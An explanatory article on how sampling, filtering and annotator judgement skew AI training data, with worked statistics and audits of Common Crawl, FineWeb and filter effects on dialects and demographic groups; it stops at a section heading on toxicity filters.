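# How sampling and subjective labelling skew AI training data, and the evidence for their effects

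## How a training set is made and how it can misrepresent the world

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To flag abusive comments automatically, a company gathers comments, pays people called *annotators* to give each one a *label*, "toxic" or "not toxic", and runs an algorithm that adjusts a model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The labelled examples form the *training set*. A training set that covers some people badly, or records one group's opinion as the correct answer, can produce a model with the same fault. *Skew* is the systematic difference between what a model learns from its training set and what it would learn from the population and labels its makers intended.

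The makers of a training set should begin by defining a *target population*, meaning the people, situations or texts that they want the system to serve or describe. This can be hard. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that AI developers should borrow the methods of survey research, but even they put off the question of whether "the population" means the people who use a model or the people it affects. For a comment filter, these can be different people, because forum members often write about people who never visit the forum.

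The makers then collect raw material and select from it, usually because there is too much of it and much of it is junk. For many tasks, annotators label what remains, following written instructions, and an aggregation rule such as a majority vote combines several judgements of one item into a single label. Training starts after these steps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the collecting and selecting in unusual detail. The team drew on 19 sources, from Wikipedia and patent filings to large crawls of the web. It filtered the crawled pages by language, web address and quality, and removed duplicates across the whole collection. Automatic classifiers then scored 7.75 billion web documents, and each document's highest score determined its quality tier. About one in eight reached the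 top tier. Filtering like this affects whose writing counts, even though nobody on such a team sets out to decide that. As *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) puts it, data are "always designed, deliberately or unintentionally".

Annotators do not label most of the text that language models learn from. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, where, as the K2-Horizon team puts it, "each token is a label for the context before it". Pretraining produces a *base model*, which can continue a text but is generally not yet suited to practical uses, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The later stages, called *post-training*, turn the base model into an assistant using example answers and ratings of the model's own answers. *Midtraining Bridges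 Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that post-training data are often orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining data. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, 1.9 trillion in an intermediate stage, and about 330 billion in its final round of training on demonstrations. Skew can enter at any of these stages, and a small set of ratings late in the process may affect the model more than its size suggests.

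### Who is in the data, and what the labels record

A poll can go wrong because the pollster reached the wrong people or because the recorded answers are inaccurate. Survey researchers classify errors this way, and *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) applies the classification to machine learning. *Errors of representation* are differences between the make-up of the data and that of the target population. *Errors of measurement* are differences between the recorded values and the true ones. If the training set is a spreadsheet, representation concerns which rows it includes, and measurement concerns the values in the cells.

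Problems of representation and labelling can overlap, because annotators are also a sample of people. Eckman and her co-authors give the example of a cyclist who is fed up with cars parked in bike lanes. Such a person may be keener than others to take a job labelling photographs of possible violations, and also quicker to see a violation in a doubtful photograph. An unrepresentative group of annotators can then produce wrong or one-sided labels. Having too many cyclists in the group would be harmless if they labelled photographs the same way as everybody else.

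Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split measurement error further by modelling an observed label as the true answer plus contributions from the difficulty of the item, the annotator's standing habits, and momentary circumstances such as tiredness. They fitted the model to 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. On this task, errors varied most from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between rounds of labelling (0.22).

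For that task, it is at least reasonable to assume that one answer is right for everyone. That may not hold for offensiveness, so Chew and colleagues include a version of the model in which each annotator has their own true answer. Some of the disagreement between annotators then no longer counts as error. The developer still has to choose whose judgement the training set should record, and no statistical method can make that choice.

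### What selection and mislabelling do to the numbers

Errors of either kind can be *random* or *systematic*. Random errors have no consistent direction and tend to average out over many examples, while systematic errors skew the data in one direction however many examples there are.

Such errors get into a model because training rewards it for matching the data. The usual objective, cross-entropy, penalises the model more heavily the lower the probability it gives to the answer in the data. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that, in pretraining, this penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training set. If one fifth of the training examples containing some phrase carry the label "offensive", training pushes the model towards giving that label a 20% probability when the phrase appears,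 other things being equal. The match is only approximate, because models also generalise from similar examples and their probabilities can be off. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared a family of models with people asked to continue a text, and found that the models' probabilities correlated well with people's choices but were poorly distributed across them.

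Now write *x* for an example, *y* for its correct label, p(x, y) for how often the pair occurs in the target population, and p_train(x, y) for how often it occurs in the training set. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, give the relation between them, which is Bayes' rule slightly rearranged:

```
p_train(x, y) = p(x, y) × Pr(selected | x, y) / Pr(selected)
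```

The denominator is the overall share of examples that are selected. It is the same for every pair, so p_train(x, y) is proportional to p(x, y) times the chance that the pair is selected. If that chance is equal for all pairs, it cancels, and the training data match p(x, y) on average.

Suppose that 100 randomly chosen forum comments contain a certain mild swear word, which is harmless in 80 of them and offensive in 20.

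| What happens to the 100 comments | Labelled harmless | Labelled offensive | Share offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| The makers keep 10 at random | 8 on average | 2 on average | 20% on average |
| A filter drops half of the harmless uses | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Annotators mislabel a quarter of the harmless uses | 60 | 40 | 40% |

Keeping only ten comments at random does not bias the estimated share of offensive uses, but it makes the estimate unreliable. The standard error, roughly the estimate's typical distance from the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share (here 20%) and n is the number of comments. It is 4 percentage points with 100 comments and about 13 with ten. Roughly one random sample of ten in every ten will contain no offensive uses.

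The filter keeps every offensive use but removes half of the harmless ones, which doubles the odds of "offensive" from 20:80 to 20:40. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) proves that selection which depends on the label always multiplies the odds by a constant within any one group of people. Doubling the odds matters most in the middle of the range. It would raise a share of 50% to 67%, but a share of 1% only to about 2%. Favier and colleagues suspect that this kind of selection was behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud, using a model that rated people without Dutch nationality as riskier. The model's training data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If citizens were more likely to report a foreigner who cheated than a Dutch national who cheated, the data would have missed much of the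 fraud by Dutch nationals. Favier and colleagues present this as a plausible explanation that has not been measured.

Selection that ignores the label does less harm. If the filter had dropped half of *all* comments with the swear word, the share of offensive ones would have stayed at 20% on average. The model would have fewer examples of the word, which would make its predictions noisier, but the filter would not skew the labels.

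Mislabelling removes no rows, so the selection formula does not cover it. Here the observed share of offensive comments is the true share that keeps its label plus the share of all comments that are harmless but labelled offensive: 20% + 80% × ¼ = 40%. Favier and colleagues show that the relation is linear, again within a group. Careless mistakes therefore need not cancel out. If annotators mislabel one comment in ten of each kind, then out of 100 comments they will label 2 offensive ones as harmless and 8 harmless ones as offensive. The offensive share rises from 20% to 26% because, although the mistakes are random, there are four times as many harmless comments to mislabel. Chew and colleagues cite a more general result, that training on error-prone labels produces systematic bias even when the individual errors are unsystematic.

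About 10 trillion of the K2-Horizon team's pretraining tokens are machine-written, and the team did not check most of them. It defends this by arguing that a worked solution containing "2+2=5" has one wrong token among thousands of good ones, and that throwing the whole solution away would do more harm than keeping the error. This argument is persuasive for random mistakes, but it would be much less so for a mistake that the generating model makes every time.

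### Why more data cures only one of these problems

The standard error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Ten thousand randomly chosen comments would bring it down to 0.4 points, small enough for the makers to stop worrying about sampling error. If the filter is still in use, 10,000 surviving comments will give a share within about half a point of 33%, which is a more precise estimate but still wrong. The share of harmless comments with a wrong label also stays at a quarter. In a more formal setting, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that the error rate computed on selectively labelled examples may differ from the true error rate even as the sample grows without limit.

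Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much size is worth when selection is not random. For any dataset drawn from a finite population, the gap between the average in the data and the average in the population is exactly

```
error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ
```

where *f* is the fraction of the population that the data include, σ is how much the quantity varies from case to case, and ρ is the correlation between having a high value and getting into the data. Treat the 100 comments as the whole population and apply the filter: *f* is 0.6, σ is 0.4, ρ comes to 0.41, and the product is 0.13, the 13 points between 20% and 33%. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero. When something else decides who gets in, even a tiny ρ is expensive. Meng estimated it at about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump in a large study of the 2016 US election.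 With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that by May 2021, a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, put first-dose uptake 17 percentage points above the official count.

These results concern averages in surveys and apply only partly to AI. Meng's identity assumes that the recorded values are true, which is why *Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that ρ cannot reveal measurement errors. A training set also doesn't need to have the same proportions as the population. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) point out that machine-learning developers deliberately oversample rare groups because they want a model that works for every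 kind of case, rather than an estimate of how common each kind is.

Weighting can also correct for selection if each example's chance of being selected is known and above zero. Cortes and colleagues show that weighting each example by the inverse of that chance restores the original distribution on average. In the forum example, each surviving harmless comment would count twice. Weighting can't bring back a kind of comment that the filter removed entirely, and it doesn't fix wrong labels, so mislabelled comments need to be relabelled.

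### How researchers find out

A *corpus audit* counts what a training set contains without training a model on it. Comparing those counts with a reliable description of the target population can show that the two differ, but for text and images such a description is often unavailable. An audit also cannot show whether the difference changed any model's behaviour. Auditors need access to the data, and the K2-Horizon team says that even developers who publish their models rarely release their training data.

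In a *comparison of finished models*, researchers instead check whether the models' behaviour matches what is known about their training data. This method tests full-size systems that people use, and it can show that skew in the data is correlated with behaviour. But finished models usually differ in size, design and post-training as well as data, and any of these may explain a difference in behaviour.

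In a *controlled training experiment*, researchers train models on data that differ in only one respect. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter describe one in which annotators judged comments for offensive language and hate speech using five layouts of the labelling task. The share of comments labelled offensive ranged from 52% to 59% depending on the layout, and the accuracy of the resulting models (averaged over the two classes) ranged from 77% to 80%. Since only the layout changed, it probably explains these differences.

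Such experiments can show cause and effect, but only for the models and data tested. Most are small because large ones are expensive, and their results do not always hold at other scales. The K2-Horizon team compared three mixtures of pretraining data in models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It predicted that the ranking would reverse at 32 billion parameters, with the best mixture becoming the worst, although the predicted gap between them was only about two points on average.

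## Which places, languages and people the raw data comes from

Developers train language models on text they can copy in bulk, mostly web pages, rather than on a random sample of everything people have written. Statisticians call a sample of whatever is easy to get a *convenience sample*. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008, has been a primary source of training text for many large language models, usually after other organisations have filtered its data. It now publishes a new crawl about once a month, and its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages.

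People without internet access write no web pages, and people who have it may write mostly in messaging apps, closed groups and other places crawlers can't reach. Sites can also restrict crawlers' access to public pages. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, a file in which a site lists what crawlers may fetch, and tries not to overload servers, so it tends to under-represent highly ranked sites. Some publishers send legal opt-out requests, which Common Crawl has listed publicly since 2025. According to Common Crawl, its crawler's requests have also included a preference for English content, so a site with a page in several languages may send the English version.

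Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta (2026), writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that the dataset should be "representative of the open web". The target population is therefore pages rather than people, so even a perfect sample would contain very little from anyone who rarely publishes online.

### Languages and their speakers

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, used the language tags stored with Common Crawl's pages to estimate that the corpus is 45.14% English and 5.19% Chinese. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report that uses Common Crawl's official statistics, gives August 2026 shares for two smaller languages. The last column of the table multiplies each share by the 2.14 billion pages in the August crawl.

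| Language | Share of pages | Native speakers | Pages per 1,000 native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.14% | about 400 million | about 2,400 |
| Chinese | 5.19% | about 1.3 billion | about 85 |
| Gujarati | 0.0127% | about 65.5 million | about 4 |
| Amharic | 0.0046% | about 35 million | about 3 |

Counting only native speakers inflates the number of English pages per speaker, because over a billion other people speak English as an additional language and many of them write in it. Divided among all 1.5 billion or so speakers, the English pages would come to about 640 per 1,000 speakers, still some 150 times the Gujarati figure. Keenable lists 122 languages that each have less than 0.1% of pages and estimates that they have roughly 1.7 billion native speakers in total. That total is uncertain because the report found a sourced speaker count for only seven of the 122.

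The small shares are also hard to measure. Common Crawl uses a detector that recognises 160 languages, and its table counts only the first language detected on each page. A page in any of the world's thousands of other languages gets a wrong label or none. *CommonLID* (2026), Common Crawl's test of language detectors on web text in 109 languages, shows that detectors still perform poorly on under-represented languages.

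It is less clear how far these shares reflect the web itself. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, says that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, and that languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* also gives English 49.5% of websites. But *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, estimates that English made up about 20% of web pages in April 2026 and Hindi 3.8%. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts Hindi on fewer than 0.1% of sites.

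Part of the gap may come from sites with several language versions. OBDILCI estimates that 15% of sites are multilingual, with five languages on average, so a survey that records one language per site would miss many pages. If OBDILCI's figures are closer to the truth, Common Crawl over-represents English even relative to the web, which is already imbalanced.

### Assigning documents to countries

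A page's language is weak evidence of where it comes from, since a page in Spanish may come from Madrid or Lima. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a country to every document in FineWeb, which is in English, and FineWeb-2, which covers other languages. These two public collections of pretraining text, drawn from Common Crawl, hold 30.9 billion documents in total.

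The method uses only a document's web address, not its text. To build it, the researchers sampled pages from crawls between 2008 and 2026 and recorded three signals for each site: a country ending such as .fr, language tags in the page's code, and language settings sent by the server. Each page counted as a weighted vote for a country. For example, a page whose country ending agreed with both language signals had a weight of 3, and a page with only the ending had a weight of 2. The researchers used the votes to produce a lookup table of about 1.3 million addresses and parts of addresses.

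For each document, a program then checks whether the address names a country, as in "country=ca". If it doesn't, the program checks whether the site is in the lookup table. If the site isn't there, the program looks for hints such as "/en-gb/", and uses the country ending only if it finds none. It ignores endings that companies everywhere use as branding, such as .ai and .tv.

This procedure found a country for 25.6% of the documents. Only 7.7% have a label in the highest confidence tier.

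To check the labels, the researchers drew 1,000 addresses from each tier and compared each label with the country given in the page's code and the country where the server is located. In the highest tier, the label matched the country in the code in 41.4% of cases and the server's country in 21.9%. All three agreed in 9.1%. In the lowest tier of the lookup table, the label matched the country in the code in 9.6% of cases and the server's country in 17.1%.

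These mismatches are not necessarily mistakes. Al Ghussin and colleagues give the example of Egyptian recipes written in Arabic and hosted on a French server under a .com address. The correct country for such a page depends on whether "country" means the author's, the reader's or the server's. The researchers therefore call their comparison a study of convergence, not a validation. Without a validation, nobody knows how often the labels identify the country where a document was written.

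### What the missing three quarters do to claims about geography

The documents the program could not place are more often English than the ones it could. An earlier version of the analysis covered all of FineWeb-2 and a small sample of the English collection, and the program found a country for 55% of those documents. The full count added 25.4 billion English documents, and subtracting the earlier totals shows that the program placed only about 19% of them. English sites often use endings such as .com and .net, which Common Crawl says cannot be mapped to a region. Common Crawl found that 55% of all addresses in an early-2025 crawl had generic endings of this kind.

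Suppose that a country has a share *s* of the placed documents, and that all the labels are right. Its share of the whole collection can then be anything in this range:

```
from 0.256 × s   to   0.256 × s + 0.744
```

The largest group among the placed documents is English from the United Kingdom, with 1.33 billion documents, or 17%. The true share of British English in the whole collection could be anywhere from 4% to 79%. The United Kingdom probably ranks above the United States because British sites often use .uk while American sites rarely use .us, not because it publishes more English. Country rankings based on placed documents therefore depend partly on how people in each country choose web addresses.

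Some contrasts are large enough to deserve attention anyway. Al Ghussin and colleagues report these counts for five regions:

| Region | English documents | Documents in the region's other main languages | Those languages' share of the region's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 719.0 million | 0.3 million | under 1% |
| Caribbean | 66.5 million | 3.6 million | 5% |
| Middle Africa | 20.5 million | 1.6 million | 5% |
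| Central America | 18.8 million | 33.9 million | 60% |
| Central Asia | 4.7 million | 15.7 million | 76% |

Oceania has roughly 15 placed documents per inhabitant, while Middle Africa, with about 200 million people, has far fewer than one. Address conventions might explain part of that difference, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it. The language column shows that a model trained on these documents will learn about the Caribbean and Middle Africa mostly from English text.

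The earlier version reported almost no text for some combinations of the same five regions and cultural topics. These gaps came from the audit's own sampling, which had shrunk the English text about fiftyfold, and they disappeared once the researchers counted the whole English collection.

Small groups of documents can also come mostly from very few websites. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined 5,954 combinations of language and country with enough text to analyse. In 34% of them, more than half of the documents came from one site. In 83 combinations, every document came from a single site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm filled with machine translations.

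### Places named in picture captions

Models that handle images learn from pictures paired with captions, and researchers have worried about the geography of such collections since at least 2017. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined five collections, drawn from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit and the wider web. They searched the captions and accompanying text for country names, nationality words such as "Japanese", capitals and selected cities. A country name scored 4 points, a nationality word 3 and a city 2. They assigned each caption to the country with the highest score and set aside captions with a tie or no match.

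The United States had the largest share of assigned captions in four of the collections, at 13.6% to 21.2%. Europe, North America and Oceania together had 61% to 76%. In the fifth, CC12M, Iceland came first with 10.2%, just ahead of the United States. This is surprising for a country of about 400,000 people, and Nayeem and Rafiei suggest that repeated content or quirks of the source pages may be responsible.

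A country's share of captions followed its share of economic output more closely than its share of population. On a logarithmic scale, economic share accounted for 61% of the variation in caption share on average across the collections, while population share alone accounted for 25%. The analysis covers only countries with at least one million people and at least one assigned caption, so it leaves out the most under-represented countries, those the captions never mention.

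The method identifies the places that captions mention, which may differ from where the photographs were taken. A picture of a French bulldog taken in Texas would presumably count towards France. An American photographing her own street has little reason to write "United States", which would make the American share of the photographs larger than the captions suggest.

The percentages are also less precise than they look. In RedCaps, the Reddit collection, the audit assigned only two captions each to Canada, China, Germany and India. With counts that small, a few different captions would change the ranking. The link with economic output is better evidence than any one country's percentage because it appears across collections.

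### A large share of pages can contain little ordinary writing

Chinese makes up about 5% of Common Crawl, a far larger share than Gujarati. To find out what those pages contain, Zhang and colleagues took 1% of the Chinese text in one crawl from each year between 2021 and 2026 and ran byte-pair encoding on it, which repeatedly merges neighbouring characters that often occur together. This produced a list of recurring strings and their frequencies. A language model then sorted the strings into normal content, adult content, gambling, gaming, online video and anomalous phrases, using web search results for each string as evidence. On strings that experts had already classified, the model chose the right category 97% of the time.

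In the 2026 sample, 79.5% of the strings, weighted by frequency, fell outside normal content, and adult content alone made up 68.7%. The share outside normal content had been 35.4% in 2021, 62.9% in 2023 and 34.8% in 2024. One crawl per year is not enough to distinguish a trend from chance differences in which spam sites the crawler reached that month.

Zhang and colleagues' claim that 68.72% of the 2026 snapshot is adult content goes further than their measurement, which counted only strings of at least three Chinese characters. Most ordinary Chinese words have one or two characters, so the count leaves out much normal writing and gives great weight to the long stock phrases that spam pages repeat. The share of *pages* that are spam could be much lower. They also measured nothing comparable for English, so their results do not show that the Chinese part of the crawl is worse than the rest.

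However, developers rarely train on the raw crawl. Zhang and colleagues checked 11 ready-made collections in the same way and found that the share of unwanted strings ranged from 83.4% in OSCAR to under 1% in five collections with stricter selection. In mC4 it was 25.4%. Two models trained on "Chinese web text" could therefore have learned from very different material.

### Why many languages do not guarantee many cultures

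A training set can include many languages and still represent a narrow range of people. One reason is that several societies can share a language while only one of them supplies most of the text. Al Ghussin and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 documents for each combination of language and country, grouped them by topic, and mapped the topics onto 14 categories such as values, norms and artefacts. They compared the resulting profiles using a distance that is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with nothing in common.

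Arabic documents from Egypt and Morocco were 0.079 apart, and English documents from India and the United States were 0.071 apart. These distances are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but far larger than random variation. When the researchers split documents from one country and language into two random halves, the halves were less than 0.002 apart in 95% of cases.

How the texts differ is much less certain. Two people who assigned topics to the 14 categories agreed only modestly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the automatic labels matched their consensus in 22% of cases. The researchers reran the comparison 1,000 times with labels scrambled at that error rate. In the version closest to their original method, the differences within the five highlighted pairs of countries always exceeded the noise, but the pairs kept the same order in only about half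 of the runs. So the Egyptian and Moroccan texts do differ, but the study doesn't reliably show in which aspects of culture, and some of the difference may come from which websites happen to dominate each sample.

Sometimes text in many languages carries much the same content. For example, a content farm that machine-translates one set of articles into 40 languages adds text in 40 languages to a corpus but hardly any new points of view.

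Nayeem and Rafiei partly tested how much the language of captions affects which places appear in them. They compared English captions from Wikipedia with a balanced set in French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The share of captions assigned to the United States fell from 20.0% to 8.5%, so language clearly matters. The ten largest economies still had 53.5% of the non-English captions, which Nayeem and Rafiei interpret as persistent economic concentration. But France, Germany and Japan are among those ten economies, so a high share was to be expected with these languages, and captions in Bengali or Swahili would have tested that interpretation more strictly.

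### Attempts to widen the sources

The easiest remedy is to point the crawler at pages it has missed. Since October 2024, Common Crawl has asked volunteers to suggest sites in languages other than English. Thom Vaughan, a Common Crawl engineer, reported in 2025 that 67 people had made 266 contributions, which added over 4,700 addresses to the crawler's starting list. The project may matter more than this number implies, because the crawler can follow links from one address to many pages. However, the number of addresses does not show how many pages the crawler gained.

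Better crawling cannot help with languages in which people have published little online, so somebody has to record speech, digitise books or pay people to write. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to make AI tools available in more languages. According to the Associated Press' *Gates Foundation aims to make AI accessible to more languages* (2026), the coalition hopes to reach more than three billion people over five years, mainly by coordinating existing efforts better. The foundation gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says that her water has broken, which a model could mistranslate as having "thrown away water".

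The coalition is less than three months old, and at its launch it announced goals but no results. Its target of "reaching" three billion people is also loose, because a company could meet it by offering a product in more languages, even if the product works poorly in them. Counts of new text and speech by language and country, along with error rates for speakers of those languages, would be more informative.

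## How filtering changes who is in the data

Developers often discard most of the web text they collect. They remove pages in the wrong language, pages with banned words, pages that one classifier rates as poor and pages that another rates as abusive. Small differences in groups' pass rates compound with each filter. If one group's pages pass each of four filters 90% of the time and everyone else's pass 95% of the time, 66% of the group's pages survive, compared with 81% of everyone else's.

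In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues found that quality filters disproportionately rated text in non-standard varieties of a language as low-quality, according to *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026). In 2024, Lucy and colleagues studied filters for English text using people's descriptions of themselves on web pages. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) credits that work with insights into how cultural biases in language filters can exclude certain groups.

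### One dialect in twelve corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language in 12 public collections of training text. This variety of English is used by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people. It has its own grammatical rules. For example, speakers can leave out "is" ("he running") or use "be" for habitual actions ("he be driving").

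The researchers used a classifier, built on Twitter posts, that estimates which demographic group's English a text most resembles. They counted the documents it matched most closely to African American English, using samples for the four largest collections.

| Collection | Documents labelled African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb, Dolma | 0.12% |
| The Pile, C4 | about 0.08% |
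| OpenWebText, Dolmino-mix, FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 was filtered relatively little and FineWeb-Edu very strictly. The top figure has a margin of error of 0.09 points. Deas and colleagues compare the shares with the make-up of the US population. This is a demanding standard, because many African Americans write standard English online and many of the web's authors live outside the US.

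The counts are also only estimates. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 texts from C4. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts that the classifier had scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those it had scored at 0.9 or above. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The speakers checked only texts scored at 0.5 or above. About 60,000 of the 280,604 C4 documents in the count scored that high, and the accuracy of the other labels is unknown.

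Even texts that contain features of African American Language can misrepresent it. The checkers thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found these features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those texts did not seem to have a human author, and others were social media posts by companies imitating the dialect. About 12% of the C4 documents labelled as African American Language shared long strings of words with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk to each other or to a chatbot.

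### Language identification

A language detector estimates the probability that a page is in a given language, such as English. Dataset makers keep the page if that probability is above a cut-off. A detector trained on little text in an English dialect may give pages in that dialect a lower probability of being English, and the filter may then remove them as foreign text.

Deas and colleagues tested one such detector along with 15 other filters. They took documents from RedPajama-v2 that their demographic classifier had confidently labelled as African American Language, and an equal number confidently labelled as White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and typical of Wikipedia. They then compared each filter's average scores for the two sets. The language detector gave lower average scores to the African American Language documents.

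This does not show how many pages a developer would lose. If the cut-off were 0.5, a fall in the average from 0.98 to 0.90 would remove very few. A more serious problem is that the researchers used only documents with a demographic score of at least 0.8, and in C4 native speakers had confirmed the dialect in less than a third of documents in that range. The lower scores may therefore be partly due to lists of search terms, which are hard to recognise as English for reasons unrelated to dialect.

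### Word blocklists

A blocklist needs no training. A program drops any page that contains a listed word, whatever the context. C4's makers used the Shutterstock list, which consists mostly of sexual words, so the filter can remove pages from sex-education sites as well as pornographic ones. Researchers can measure the blocklist's effect because C4 also exists in a version without it.

| | Without the list | With the list | Removed |
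|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Labelled African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

Documents in the dialect were thus almost five times as likely to be removed, and their share of the corpus fell by about a third. If the list removed mislabelled documents, such as spammy lists of search terms, more often than real ones, the true loss is smaller than 37%. It could also be larger. Deas and colleagues used another program to count 17 grammatical constructions, and all of them became rarer after the blocklist was applied, so the loss is unlikely to be only an artefact. Leaving out "is" was the most common construction in the unfiltered version, but it fell far down the ranking after filtering.

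The list did partly work. The native speakers judged that fewer of the surviving texts were inappropriate for a language model to produce, or reinforced stereotypes. They still judged 28.9% of the surviving texts to be inappropriate and 24.5% to reinforce stereotypes, but these percentages are very rough because the speakers agreed so little with each other on both questions.

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied how such filters affect the people whom documents mention, rather than the people who write them. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 crawl, found the people named in them, and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They use "post-colonial" to include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They then ran seven filters and counted the mentions each one removed.

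| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase blocklist | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
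| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that women are the group most affected by the five harm filters. Women did have the highest removal rates, but their share of all mentions barely changed, falling from 21.5% before filtering to 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, which had the largest effect of the five. The similarity filters removed so many more men than women that the one based on OpenWebText raised women's share to 24.7%. Some of the loss was also intended, since the occupation that the harm filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. The method finds only people with a Wikidata entry, so it provides little evidence about how pages treat people who aren't well known.

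Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked beyond famous names by including words for genders and nationalities. They collected sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among these, the Shutterstock list had flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people, and 61.4% of those about women compared with 47.3% of those about men. The researchers interpret this as over-flagging. But the percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they cannot show how often filtering removes mentions of transgender people.

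Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the study and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary web text may be lower.

### Classifiers trained to recognise good text

To build a quality filter, developers typically train a small classifier to distinguish a source they trust from random web pages. The classifier then scores each new page by its resemblance to the trusted source, so the choice of source determines what counts as quality. One common source is OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes.

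FineWeb-Edu's makers used a newer method. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that they had the language model Llama 3 score about 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a smaller model to imitate the scores. They kept only pages that scored 3 or more, which removed about 92% of the data.

Across all types of filter, 13 of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested gave lower average scores to African American Language than to White Mainstream English. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good text. In a second test, they compared interviews, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Most of the filters gave the highest scores to the interviews, which are the best record of everyday speech but are rare online. Scores therefore depend on the kind of text as well as the dialect, and the first test did not separate the two.

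African American Language makes up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the subset kept by an education filter. This roughly thirtyfold fall means the filter removed documents in the dialect at a higher rate than other text. It may have removed many of them because they were song lyrics or forum posts, which aren't very educational in any dialect, rather than because of their grammar or spelling.

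*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) provides better evidence that style alone affects the scores. It compared 100,000 web documents with versions rephrased in the style of Wikipedia. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two similar classifiers rose by about 0.4. Some of the increase may be deserved, if the rephrasing also made the documents clearer. Still, it suggests that a good explanation can miss the cut-off in an informal style but pass in an encyclopaedic one. The experiment did not include dialects.

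Neither Deas and colleagues nor the study of Wikipedia style trained language models on the filtered text. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested finished models, including GPT-5.5, and found that they reasoned less accurately when the same problems were in African American English instead of standard American English. Yang traced differences through several stages of training but did not compare filters. The evidence on quality filters and dialect therefore covers only the filters' effect on the corpus. The filters plausibly contribute to the gap in performance, but none of these experiments measures by how much.

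### Toxicity filters

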